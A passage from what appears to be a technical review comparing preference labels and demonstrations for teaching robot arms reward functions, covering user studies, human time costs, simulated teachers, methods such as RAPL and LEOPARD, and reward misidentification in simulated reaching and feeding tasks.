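Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real Fetch arm to move its gripper close to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. Each participant trained the arm in two ways. For *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward from demonstrations alone, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 queries. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both).

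Palan and colleagues had chosen these budgets because they taught a simulated learner about equally well. The budgets were not equally effective with real people, and five human demonstrations were less useful than five simulated ones. This was partly because many participants struggled to steer the arm, and partly because the robot trained on demonstrations alone often learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. When the block stood closer to the robot in a test, the robot made no attempt to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training layouts would have helped.

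Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), though a study of 15 people can't establish that the two methods are equally easy. Several complained about the wait, since the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and each answer provided only one bit of information. Fifteen queries at that speed take about 11 minutes, more than a third of the roughly 30 minutes of human time that training took. This wait is avoidable, and Bıyık and colleagues later sped up the search by preparing 500,000 candidate queries in advance.

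Because of the keyboard, the 2019 result may also make demonstrations look harder than they are now. In the user study of *TeleDex* (2026), people collected successful demonstrations on two simple simulated tasks faster with a newer phone-based interface than with a keyboard or a 3D mouse.

### Questions that people can't answer

One of Palan and colleagues' participants found it tricky to tell what the queries were asking, partly because of how the queries were selected. The selection rule was meant to pick the pair of clips that would eliminate the most candidate weights whichever clip the person chose. If $p$ is the average predicted probability of choosing the first clip, a pair's score is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Two identical clips get the maximum score of 0.5, even though choosing between them reveals nothing about the person's preferences. The entropy sampling in *PEBBLE* has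 the same flaw.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced this rule with the *information gain*,

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right],$$

where $H(q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $q$, in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew $w$. For identical clips the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. If half of the candidate weights favour one clip with 95% confidence and the other half favour the other clip as strongly, it is $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$. In tests with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real arm, participants rated the questions chosen in this way as easier on every task. The formula also gives a stopping rule. If researchers put a price on a person's answer, in the same units as information, the robot should stop asking when even the best question costs more than it is expected to reveal.

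Hejna and Sadigh ran into the same problem when they replaced the simulated teacher in their few-shot method with a person. They chose pairs of clips on which their reward models disagreed, but these pairs often looked identical to a human because the clips might differ only by a slight change in the arm's joints. The researchers added a skip button, picked half of the Meta-World queries at random, and let the robot practise longer between rounds of questions.

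With the few-shot method, one expert user trained policies using 64 labels on Window Close and 100 on Door Close. *PEBBLE*, with the same number of labels, could not solve Window Close at all. On these tasks, the user also skipped fewer questions with the few-shot method than with *PEBBLE*, and the user's answers matched the true reward more often. Late in training on Window Close, the user compared a closed window with an open one under the few-shot method, but two arm positions that were hard to tell apart under *PEBBLE*. Pretraining had led the robot to the window sooner, which made the comparisons easier to judge, a benefit that label counts don't measure.

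A more detailed answer could provide more information per question, but it also takes more effort to give. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people move a slider to show how much they preferred one trajectory over another. After 10 slider answers, the reward model predicted further answers better than after 10 plain choices. But participants found plain choices easier, and they did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly differently between the two methods.

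### What an hour buys

Tian and colleagues took about a day to collect 200 rankings on a real arm, which is 2.4 minutes per ranking if a day means eight working hours. Most of that time probably went on running the robot and putting objects back, because picking the better of two short videos takes less than 2.4 minutes. Reusing recordings could reduce the time, since 21 attempts give 210 possible pairs.

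Labels are much quicker in a simulator. Hejna and Sadigh's expert trained four policies at once and answered up to 400 queries in about an hour on Door Close. The expert's times on their four tasks work out to 9 to 11 seconds per query, including waits while the policies trained. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), where people chose signals for a robot to make, each query took 27 seconds on average. Torne and colleagues collected labels about 1.85 times as fast by asking several questions about each pair of videos, because the annotator watched each pair only once.

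The time for a demonstration varies just as widely:

- In *DexViTac* (2026), a study of tasks for robot hands, a demonstration took 112 seconds by *teleoperation*, which means steering the robot remotely. It took 14.5 seconds with a device that records a person's own hand movements. The study also reports 84 teleoperated demonstrations per hour, which would be 43 seconds each, so the slower figure is uncertain.
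- In *HuMI* (2026), experienced users made 18 valid demonstrations in 15 minutes by teleoperating a humanoid robot, or 50 seconds each. Without the robot they made 60, or 15 seconds each.
- In *HAND Me the Data* (2025), two people new to the system demonstrated movements more than three times as fast with their own hands as with a virtual-reality controller.

The table converts some of these figures into minutes. These minutes include time people spend waiting, and they rest on the assumptions that people never slow down and that everyone's time is equally valuable. The demonstration times leave out setup and practice.

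| Feedback | Time for one | Minutes for 10 | Minutes for 50 | Minutes for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on short simulated clips | 10 s | 1.7 | 8.3 | 42 |
| Label at the slower measured pace | 27 s | 4.5 | 22.5 | 113 |
| Ranking on a real arm, eight-hour day | 144 s | 24 | 120 | 600 |
| Demonstration without the robot | 15 s | 2.5 | 12.5 | 63 |
| Teleoperated demonstration, faster figure | 50 s | 8.3 | 42 | 208 |
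| Teleoperated demonstration, slower figure | 112 s | 19 | 93 | 467 |

Giving 250 preference labels, the smaller of Ni and colleagues' two simulated budgets, takes a person between 42 minutes and 10 hours. Giving 50 demonstrations, a common number for fine-tuning a policy, takes between 13 and 93 minutes. Labeling simulated clips takes about 50 minutes less than slow teleoperation. If the labels are rankings on a real arm, however, they take more than eight hours longer than the demonstrations. A slow teleoperated demonstration takes as long as 11 quick labels but less time than one real-arm ranking. These figures compare only the person's time, and the two budgets would not necessarily teach a robot equally well.

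When a person gives very few demonstrations, setup and practice, which the table leaves out, can take longer than the demonstrations themselves. Two slow demonstrations take less than four minutes. *SuperSuit* (2026) counts resets and failed attempts in its collection times but excludes about 10 minutes of calibration for each hardware configuration and another 3 when the workspace or operator changes. Adding these brings the total for two demonstrations to about 17 minutes, enough time for about 100 quick labels. Practice can take far longer. *HuMI*'s experienced users had spent over 10 hours on each system, enough time for 3,600 quick labels, though an operator who records thousands of demonstrations can spread those hours across them.

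With some interfaces, people can't demonstrate certain tasks at all. In *DexDirect* (2026), people had equal time with three interfaces and made 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the arm directly, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop, an older system. With AnyTeleop, nobody managed to wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard, partly because people had trouble controlling how hard the robot pressed on the board. The time per successful demonstration is therefore undefined for those two tasks, but the same people could presumably still have judged which of two attempts wiped the board better.

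Kinds of feedback also differ in physical effort, which minutes don't measure. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues compared their participants' answers to a standard workload questionnaire with data from an earlier study, in which other people had corrected a robot by moving its arm by hand. Each group had 12 people. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the preference queries and 31.7 for the corrections by hand. They found no evidence that queries took more mental effort. Someone who can't move an arm can't demonstrate by hand at all. But comparisons can be tiring too. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which is about assistive robots for people with paralysis, tested a method that needed up to 153 comparisons to cover every pair, and stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Finishing all 153 in that time would have required an answer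 about every 12 seconds. Two other ways of collecting preferences took about 4 and 6 minutes on average.

### Simulated teachers and real ones

A simulated teacher never gets tired or needs to watch a clip twice, but it can make mistakes if an experimenter programs them in. The imperfect teachers in *B-Pref* include one that errs 10% of the time and others that answer inconsistently, focus on the end of a clip, skip pairs or declare ties. Lee and colleagues started from the choice formula with reliability $\beta$, but replaced the total reward of a clip with

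$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in the clip and $r_t$ the true reward at step $t$. The inconsistent teacher has $\beta = 1$. The short-sighted one has $\gamma = 0.9$, which means that the first step of a 25-step clip counts only 8% as much as the last, while $\gamma$ is 1 for all the others. The threshold for skipping a pair or declaring a tie is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip of that length.

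Lee and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times with each teacher on two walking tasks and two Meta-World tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into. Wrong answers often hurt performance, but skips and ties did little harm, and on the harder walking task they worked better than a perfect teacher's answers. This supports Hejna and Sadigh's skip button, since a person who can't see a difference helps more by saying so than by guessing. Training the reward model to treat every label as slightly uncertain, a standard precaution against errors, barely helped.

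*B-Pref* also shows how simulation can favour questions that are hard for people. On the four-legged walking task, choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties than choosing pairs at random, but produced better policies. A program can declare a tie instantly, but a person has to watch both clips, perhaps repeatedly, before deciding they are equally good. The simulation also applies the same 10% error rate to every pair, whereas people probably make most of their mistakes on clips that look alike, which uncertainty sampling tends to pick.

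In Hejna and Sadigh's test with four users on a simple simulated arm, performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. All four users knew robotics or machine learning, so other people might fall below 75% more often. If a quarter of answers are wrong at random, each answer carries at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1. A task that needs 250 fully informative answers would then need about 1,300, which would take 3.7 hours at 10 seconds each.

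A label that disagrees with the true reward isn't always a mistake. When Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to label clips, most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip in some ambiguous pairs because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the interface displayed the scores. More labels from these volunteers would move the reward model further from the true reward, which would count as a failure on a benchmark even if the volunteers liked the resulting robot better.

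Results from simulated teachers are still useful for comparing algorithms that use similar queries. They are much less reliable for comparing methods that use different kinds of query, because equal numbers of labels can then take very different amounts of human time. Small trials with the researchers as labellers only partly fix this. In *CLARIFY* (2025), a study of ambiguous queries, the researchers gave 20 to 100 labels per run on 1.5-second clips. They already knew the tasks, so their answers are weak evidence of how long newcomers would take or how often they would be unable to choose.

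## The two kinds of reward compared on the same tasks

To compare the two kinds of reward fairly, researchers have to train the same robot on the same task with each and keep everything else fixed. Tian and colleagues came close in 2023 with a simulated arm, and in 2024 they added tests on a real arm. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses both kinds of feedback. It computes the reward by comparing the robot's behaviour with expert videos, and it uses preference labels to determine which details count in that comparison.

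### Labels that tune the representation

A reward model that reads camera images usually has to learn from the labels both which details of an image matter and how much reward to give for them. RAPL uses the labels only to learn which details matter, then computes the reward from those details using optimal transport.

The person watches three videos and ranks them from best to worst. Tian and colleagues interpret the ranking as a judgement about similarity, in which the second-best video resembles the best one more than the worst does. Let $d(a,b)$ be the optimal-transport cost of matching the frames of videos $a$ and $b$ in the network's current representation. If $a$ is the best video, $b$ the second and $c$ the worst, the probability of the person's answer is

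$$P = \frac{e^{-d(a,b)}}{e^{-d(a,b)} + e^{-d(a,c)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of rewards. If both costs start at 0.5, the probability is 50%. Training adjusts the representation to bring the good videos closer together and move the bad one away. If the costs become 0.2 and 1.2, the probability rises to 73%.

Suppose the best video shows the arm holding a bag of chips by its left edge, the second shows it holding the right edge, and the worst shows it squeezing the middle. To fit this ranking, the network has to give little weight to which edge the arm holds and a lot of weight to whether the gripper crushes the bag.

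The assumption works less well when one quality makes up for another. A video in which the arm moves much faster but passes much closer to a laptop might rank just below the best video, and RAPL would then train the network to treat the two as alike despite these important differences.

A ranked triplet also contains more feedback than a single preference label. Sorting three videos by comparing pairs takes two or three answers, so 150 triplets correspond to 300 to 450 labels.

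### Pushing two objects together

In the main simulated task, a Franka arm pushes two objects to a goal region, and the owner wants it to push them together instead of one at a time. The true reward is

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - d_{12},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the objects' distances from the goal and $d_{12}$ is the distance between them. Two objects side by side, 10 centimetres from the goal, earn about −10. If the arm pushes one of them to the goal and leaves the other behind, the reward falls to about −20, although the scene now looks closer to finished.

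Tian and colleagues trained RAPL and a direct preference reward on the same 150 triplets, ranked by a simulated teacher. The direct preference reward turns each image into a score, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. After training, RAPL matched each of the robot's attempts to the closest of 10 expert videos. Five other rewards used the same matching formula with different image networks, including one trained by temporal cycle consistency on 500 demonstrations. All the policies received the true positions of the objects, so only the rewards depended on images.

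With RAPL the robot succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. With every other learned reward it succeeded about 10% of the time or less. In a harder version with six objects, the arm had to pick out the two rectangular blocks, ignore colour, and use one block to push the other. The robot succeeded about 65% of the time with RAPL, and again about 10% or less with the other learned rewards.

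The table shows the rank correlation between most of these rewards and the true reward within each of 100 videos. A value of 1 means the two rewards always rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Reward | Source of the representation | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 triplets | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct preference reward | 150 triplets | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Matching, MVP adapted to the task | Filling in hidden parts of images, including images of the task | 0.19 | 0.11 |
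| Matching, MVP | Filling in hidden parts of images | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Matching, R3M | Videos of human activities with descriptions | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Matching, ImageNet | Classifying photographs | −0.09 | −0.02 |

RAPL's success depended on both preference labels and expert videos, so it does not show that demonstrations are better than preferences. Matching the expert videos with generic image networks produced rewards almost unrelated to the true one. The reward learned directly from preferences followed the true reward better than any of these, but it was still not good enough to teach the task. The labels were much more useful for tuning the representation than for predicting the reward, and the expert videos were useful only in a suitable representation.

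The cycle-consistency network failed even though it had learned from 500 demonstrations of this task. Tian and colleagues explain that it represents only progress towards the goal, so it rewards the arm for pushing a single object there. In a simpler two-dimensional task where the owner cared only about progress, a reward from the cycle-consistency network and RAPL with 150 triplets led to similar success rates. The 500 demonstrations were enough for the network to learn progress, but it could not learn the owner's other preferences from them using an objective based on the order of frames.

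### Fewer triplets, and twice as many

RAPL kept most of its success with far fewer labels. It succeeded about 65% of the time with 100 triplets, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Each additional triplet raised the success rate by about half a percentage point between 25 and 50 triplets, but by only a tenth of a point between 100 and 150.

Tian and colleagues also doubled the direct reward's data to 300 triplets. They describe the improvement as slight and report that RAPL still outperformed it "by 75% with 50% less training data". They don't define the 75%, but it can't mean percentage points, because RAPL only reached about 70%. If RAPL's success rate was 1.75 times as high, the direct reward reached 40%, which would be a large improvement on 10%. If the direct reward's success rate was 75% lower than RAPL's, it reached about 18%, which fits the description better. On either reading, RAPL with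 25 triplets did better than the direct reward with 300.

After 350 rounds of training, the policy scored highly under the direct reward, but its true success rate was still close to zero. Poor optimisation therefore doesn't explain the failure, which looks like reward misidentification. Tian and colleagues don't report how well the reward model predicted held-out labels, a result that would settle the question.

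Maps of the image regions that contributed most to each representation suggest a cause. The direct reward relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, and with 300 triplets it shifted only slightly towards the objects. RAPL relied on the objects, the point of contact and the goal. A reward based on the arm's appearance can fit a few hundred rankings by coincidence, because good and bad videos also tend to differ in how the arm moves.

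RAPL's representation also transferred to another arm. Tian and colleagues trained it on videos of the Franka and used it to reward a Kuka. The reward's correlation with the true reward fell to 0.47, but the policy still succeeded about as often as one trained on the true reward. The direct reward's correlation was 0.31, and its policy almost never succeeded. If this holds more generally, replacing a robot would not require labeling everything again.

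### Why the comparison favours RAPL

RAPL used 10 expert videos that the direct reward did not. A fairer test would also have trained the direct reward on those videos, for example by ranking them above the robot's own attempts. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the objective and how much from the extra demonstrations. However, the results for the five other matching rewards show that the videos alone were not enough.

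The direct reward was also frozen before the robot began to practise, so new labels could not correct it as they can in *PEBBLE*. Labelling a few of the high-scoring failures might have helped more than adding 150 triplets of older behaviour. RAPL's reward was frozen too, but the robot can score well only by resembling the expert videos, which limits how far the reward can go wrong.

The videos that the simulated teacher ranked were also unusually informative. Tian and colleagues chose them to range roughly evenly from very bad to very good under the true reward, which is possible only when the true reward is already known. A real owner would probably start with many similar failures, so the labels would contain less information.

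Both methods used an image network pretrained on photographs and tuned only its last layer, which turns the network's features into 32 numbers. Using the same setup makes the comparison fairer, but it may limit the direct reward more. If the pretrained features describe the objects poorly, training the last layer on more labels can only partly compensate. The test therefore doesn't show what a direct reward could learn if the whole network were tuned on the labels.

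300 triplets are few compared with the thousands of labels per Meta-World task in the *PEBBLE* experiments, even though those robots received object positions instead of images, which makes the reward easier to learn. The result is good evidence that RAPL works better with a few hundred rankings, but weak evidence about larger preference datasets.

### Twenty real rankings

The 2024 experiments used a real Franka arm and a person's judgements. Tian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks, deliberately including different ways of doing each task, and trained a policy to copy the demonstrations. The person wanted the arm to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and pick up a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. The policy usually completed the tasks, but often not in the way the person wanted.

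The owner ranked 20 triplets of the policy's attempts. RAPL learned a reward from them and used it to produce 200 artificial rankings. To improve the policy without trial and error on the arm, Tian and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a policy to fit preferences directly. For a preferred motion plan $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, it increases

$$\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right),$$

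where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy, $\pi$ the new one, $\alpha$ a fixed weight, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. Before training, the two policies are identical and the probability is 50%. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the chance of the good plan and halving the chance of the bad one raises it to 80%.

The table gives the share of 15 test trials per task that the owner judged good, rounded to one decimal place. "Real labels only" means the policy trained directly on 100 human rankings, without a reward model.

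| Policy | Human rankings | Cup | Fork | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Real labels only | 100 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct preference reward | 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct preference reward | 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Matching, cycle consistency | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Matching, MVP | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
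| Matching, R3M | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

With 20 human rankings, RAPL did as well on average as using 100 directly, hence the claim that it needs a fifth of the feedback. If 200 rankings take a day, as Tian and colleagues estimate, collecting 80 fewer saves about three hours of work per task. But nobody tested whether using 50 or 70 human rankings directly would have been enough to match RAPL, so the one-fifth figure is not precise. The RAPL policy also trained on 200 rankings in total, twice as many as the policy with real labels only, although a machine produced them.

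RAPL had roughly 30 good trials out of 45, compared with 12 for the direct reward with the same 20 rankings, a difference too large to be luck. Its lead over the direct reward with 60 rankings was about seven or eight trials, which could be due to chance.

On the real arm, tripling the number of rankings raised the direct reward's score from 0.3 to 0.7 on the cup and from 0.1 to 0.4 on the fork, but didn't change it on the bag. This is more encouraging for preference labels than the slight gain in simulation.

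The benefit of the rankings also varied by task. Matching with the cycle-consistency network, which used no rankings, scored 0.6 on the bag task, almost the same as RAPL, but only 0.1 on the fork task, below the original policy. An owner would have trouble knowing in advance which result to expect.

### One loss for both kinds of feedback

RAPL uses preference labels to learn the representation and demonstrations to define the reward. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) instead train a single reward model on both. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as behaviour that the person prefers to everything the robot has done so far. This is close to the test that the RAPL experiments lack, although none of LEOPARD's four simulated tasks involves manipulation.

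For a demonstration $\tau^*$ and the set $A$ of the robot's own trajectories, the probability that the person would choose the demonstration is

$$P = \frac{e^{R(\tau^*)}}{e^{R(\tau^*)} + \sum_{\tau \in A} e^{R(\tau)}}.$$

If the demonstration has a total reward of 3 and the robot's three attempts have 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives 64%. Training increases this figure by raising the demonstration's reward and lowering the attempts' rewards, especially that of the best-scoring one. With a single attempt in $A$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so the same loss also works for preference labels. Jeon and colleagues' version can rarely be computed because it sums over every possible trajectory, but LEOPARD needs only the recorded trajectories.

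It can also use rankings among the demonstrations, and deliberately bad demonstrations, which it places below the robot's own behaviour.

Brown and colleagues point out that a reward model can easily distinguish demonstrations from a beginner's attempts because the two look very different. The model can therefore fit the demonstrations after learning very little about what makes one ordinary attempt better than another. Preference labels compare attempts that are more alike, so they are harder to fit but more useful for learning to rank ordinary attempts.

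Brown and colleagues generated all the feedback by computer from the true reward. To set the budgets, they looked for the number of labels, and separately the number of demonstrations, with which LEOPARD did moderately well. The mixed condition received half of each. The table gives the average final true reward over 16 runs, with standard errors. Higher is better, and scores are not comparable between tasks.

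| Feedback | Half Cheetah (running) | Cliff Walking (grid) | Lunar Lander | Ant (four-legged walking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations only | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Half of each | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |

The table shows that labels could replace half of the demonstrations on three of the four tasks without a clear loss. It can't show how many labels a demonstration is worth, because Brown and colleagues chose the budgets by performance. Mixing the two was not clearly better than using demonstrations alone on any task, since the gains on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking are smaller than the uncertainty. The Cliff Walking averages leave out two or three of the 16 runs in each condition with demonstrations, because those runs had extremely low scores.

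Cliff Walking is a simple example of a task where labels alone can fail to show where the goal is, while a demonstration does show it. The agent loses 1 point per step for 250 steps unless it reaches the goal, so a score of −252 means it stayed away from the cliff but almost never got to the goal.

The choice of objective made a bigger difference than the mix of feedback. With the same half-and-half budget, Brown and colleagues also trained a reward on the demonstrations first and then refined it with labels, the usual way of combining the two. On Half Cheetah, the best version of this approach scored 1,540, compared with 5,650 for LEOPARD. An adversarial method that also used labels scored 25. On Ant, LEOPARD scored 2,630, and no version of either alternative scored above 150.

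Part of LEOPARD's lead may come from rankings of the demonstrations, which it received and the other methods can't use. LEOPARD also isn't always the best choice. With demonstrations alone on Cliff Walking, DeepIRL, an older method that infers the reward from demonstrations, scored up to 849, compared with LEOPARD's 580.

### Six kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of simulated feedback on ten tasks. The six are comparisons, demonstrations, ratings from 1 to 10, corrections of the robot's behaviour, scores for groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. Six of the tasks involve walking, running or swimming, three involve driving, and only one, Meta-World's Sweep Into, involves manipulation.

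Each kind of feedback had a budget of 10,000 items. Segments for comparisons and demonstrations were up to 50 steps long. Metz and colleagues trained the reward model to score expert segments above segments of random movement because this worked better than comparing them with other flawed behaviour. They then froze each reward model and trained a policy with it.

Scores for groups of states and comparisons between groups usually did best, but demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Across the tasks, other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons, which is evidence against treating comparisons as the default. However, the experiments used far more feedback than one owner could supply. At 10 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take about 28 hours.

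The demonstrations were also better than those a person would normally record, because they included recoveries from mistakes. The expert programs started from situations that weaker policies had reached and continued the task from there. To record such demonstrations on a real arm, a person would first have to put the arm and the objects into each bad position.

Metz and colleagues found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to how well the resulting policy performed. On the humanoid walking task, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward but produced policies almost as good as the expert, while on Ant, rewards with a high correlation produced poor policies.

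The correlations in the RAPL experiments are weaker evidence than the success rates, because potential shaping can lower the correlation without changing the best policy, and reward misidentification can occur even when the correlation on recorded behaviour is high. The direct preference reward had a higher correlation than generic matching, but this lead may have had little practical value.

Averaging the six reward models did not reliably combine their strengths. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback on Half Cheetah, but no better than a typical one on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task.

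When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of feedback items on the six walking, running and swimming tasks, every kind of feedback became less effective. Comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and scores for groups of states lost more. The test may have caused part of that loss, because they drew the smaller sets from the full data without recalculating the rating scale or the groups. The result supports using comparisons when feedback is scarce, at least in tasks where the robot moves its own body without handling objects.

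## Whether more preference labels close the gap

In Tian and colleagues' pushing task, doubling the number of rankings to 300 improved the direct preference reward only slightly. *PEBBLE* matched the true reward on six manipulation tasks with thousands of labels, so 300 rankings may have been too few. Testing this would require training the same method on the same task with different numbers of labels.

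### Success rates from 5 to 4,000 labels

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained policies on five Meta-World tasks with 500 to 4,000 labels from a simulated teacher. They compared two methods. One fits a reward model in the usual way. The other has no reward model and instead adjusts the critic until the rewards implied by its estimates predict the labels. The implied reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

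$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of the total reward from that action onwards and $V$ the estimate from the next state $s'$ onwards. If the estimates are 10 and 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the action itself must be worth about 1.1.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Method | 500 labels | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
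|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | Reward model | 66 | 49 | 55 | 78 |
| Button Press | Implied reward | 53 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Drawer Open | Reward model | 66 | 87 | 90 | 95 |
| Drawer Open | Implied reward | 62 | 79 | 90 | 97 |
| Sweep Into | Reward model | 33 | 46 | 63 | 71 |
| Sweep Into | Implied reward | 35 | 48 | 59 | 66 |
| Plate Slide | Reward model | 55 | 57 | 24 | 55 |
| Plate Slide | Implied reward | 53 | 56 | 55 | 55 |
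| Assembly | Reward model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Assembly | Implied reward | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With the implied reward, average success rose from 41% to 63%, or about seven percentage points for each doubling of the labels. Almost all of the gain came from the first three tasks. Success on Plate Slide stayed near 55%, and success on Assembly barely rose above zero. A shortage of labels may not have limited success on Plate Slide. When Luu and colleagues trained a policy with the true reward on other recordings of that task, it succeeded only 56% of the time.

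These figures combine the effect of more labels with the effect of more recordings, because the policies learned only from the labelled clips. A robot with 4,000 labels had eight times as much behaviour to learn from as one with 500. The *PAWS* experiments, which compare 50 labels with 500 on ten Meta-World tasks, suggest how much the extra recordings help, because they include behavioural cloning, which uses no preferences. Its average success rose from 46% to 57% with the larger set. The implied-reward method gained only slightly more, rising from 46% to 60%. The new method in *PAWS* rose from 51% to 78%, which more recordings alone can't plausibly explain.

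With 50 labels, three of the preference methods did worse than cloning. Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks, and policies trained on their labels generally beat cloning. Nobody tested the effect of collecting more human labels.

Luu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the number of labels. They varied it from 5 to 1,000 while keeping the policy's training recordings the same. Without pseudo-labels, matching the true reward took 50 to 100 labels on walking and hopping tasks, compared with about 1,000 on Meta-World. The exception was one hopping dataset, where none of the methods tested worked with labels from a simulated teacher, even in large quantities, so the researchers used human labels instead.

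More labels can close the gap to the true reward. But all three sets of experiments use offline learning, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, whereas a robot that practises freely can move far from it.

### Accurate predictions, failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, went up to 52,326 labels and let the robot practise freely. They used three simulated tasks:

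- In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target.
- In Feeding, a robot arm carries pieces of food on a spoon to a person's mouth.
- In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a particular spot on a person's arm.

They made recordings of varied quality by running an expert policy and replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A simulated teacher then compared every pair of recordings, which gave 780 labels for 40 recordings, 7,140 for 120 and 52,326 for 324. The reward model received measurements such as positions and forces instead of images, and the measurements included everything needed to work out the true reward. They then trained a policy on the fitted reward model for a million steps. The table shows averages over three runs. Accuracy is the share of 1,770 held-out pairs on which the reward model picked the same recording as the teacher.

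| Task | Labels | Accuracy | Success | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96% | 44% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 92% | 0% | 97% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 93% | 1% | 97% |

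The failure comes from reward misidentification, not poor policy training. On Reacher with the most labels, the failing policy averaged 45 points under the learned reward, compared with only 3 for a policy trained on the true reward. The robot had successfully maximised the wrong reward. On the other two tasks, the failing policy also scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward.

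More labels helped on Feeding, but not enough to close the gap. On Reacher, the average true reward fell from about −13 with the fewest labels to −43 with the most, a worse result than the success rates suggest. The policy trained on the true reward earned about −6.

Tien and colleagues found a similar failure on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, but not on Half Cheetah, a running task. On Half Cheetah, the learned reward was wrong with 780 labels but roughly right with 7,140 or more. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the reward model's inputs. The robot still ran poorly with the largest set of labels, but because of the policy training rather than the learned reward.

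The study didn't test any demonstration-based objective, so it can't show that demonstrations would have worked better. Such a test would have been easy to add because the recordings included undisturbed runs by the expert policy.

### The spinning arm and the spoon behind the head

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. In the recordings, speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the true reward is $-d$, where $d$ is the distance to the target, and the learned reward is $-d + 0.01v$, where $v$ is the speed. If $v$ never exceeds 5 in the recordings, the extra term adds at most 0.05 and rarely changes which of two recordings scores higher. But an arm that spins at a speed of 200, far faster than any in the recordings, gains 2 points from that term, more than it would gain by closing a distance of 1.

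In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and then past it. Let $y$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward falls as the distance $|y|$ grows, but the learned reward behaved more like $-y$. In front of the face, both rewards are higher at $y=0.1$ than at $y=0.3$. Behind the head, at $y=-0.2$, the true reward's distance term is −0.2, but the learned reward is 0.2, which is higher than its value of 0 at the mouth.

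In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so both rewards predict the same answer to almost every query. Their cross-entropy losses are therefore almost the same, whether there are 780 labels or 52,326. Only a clip with the spoon behind the head would reveal the mistake.

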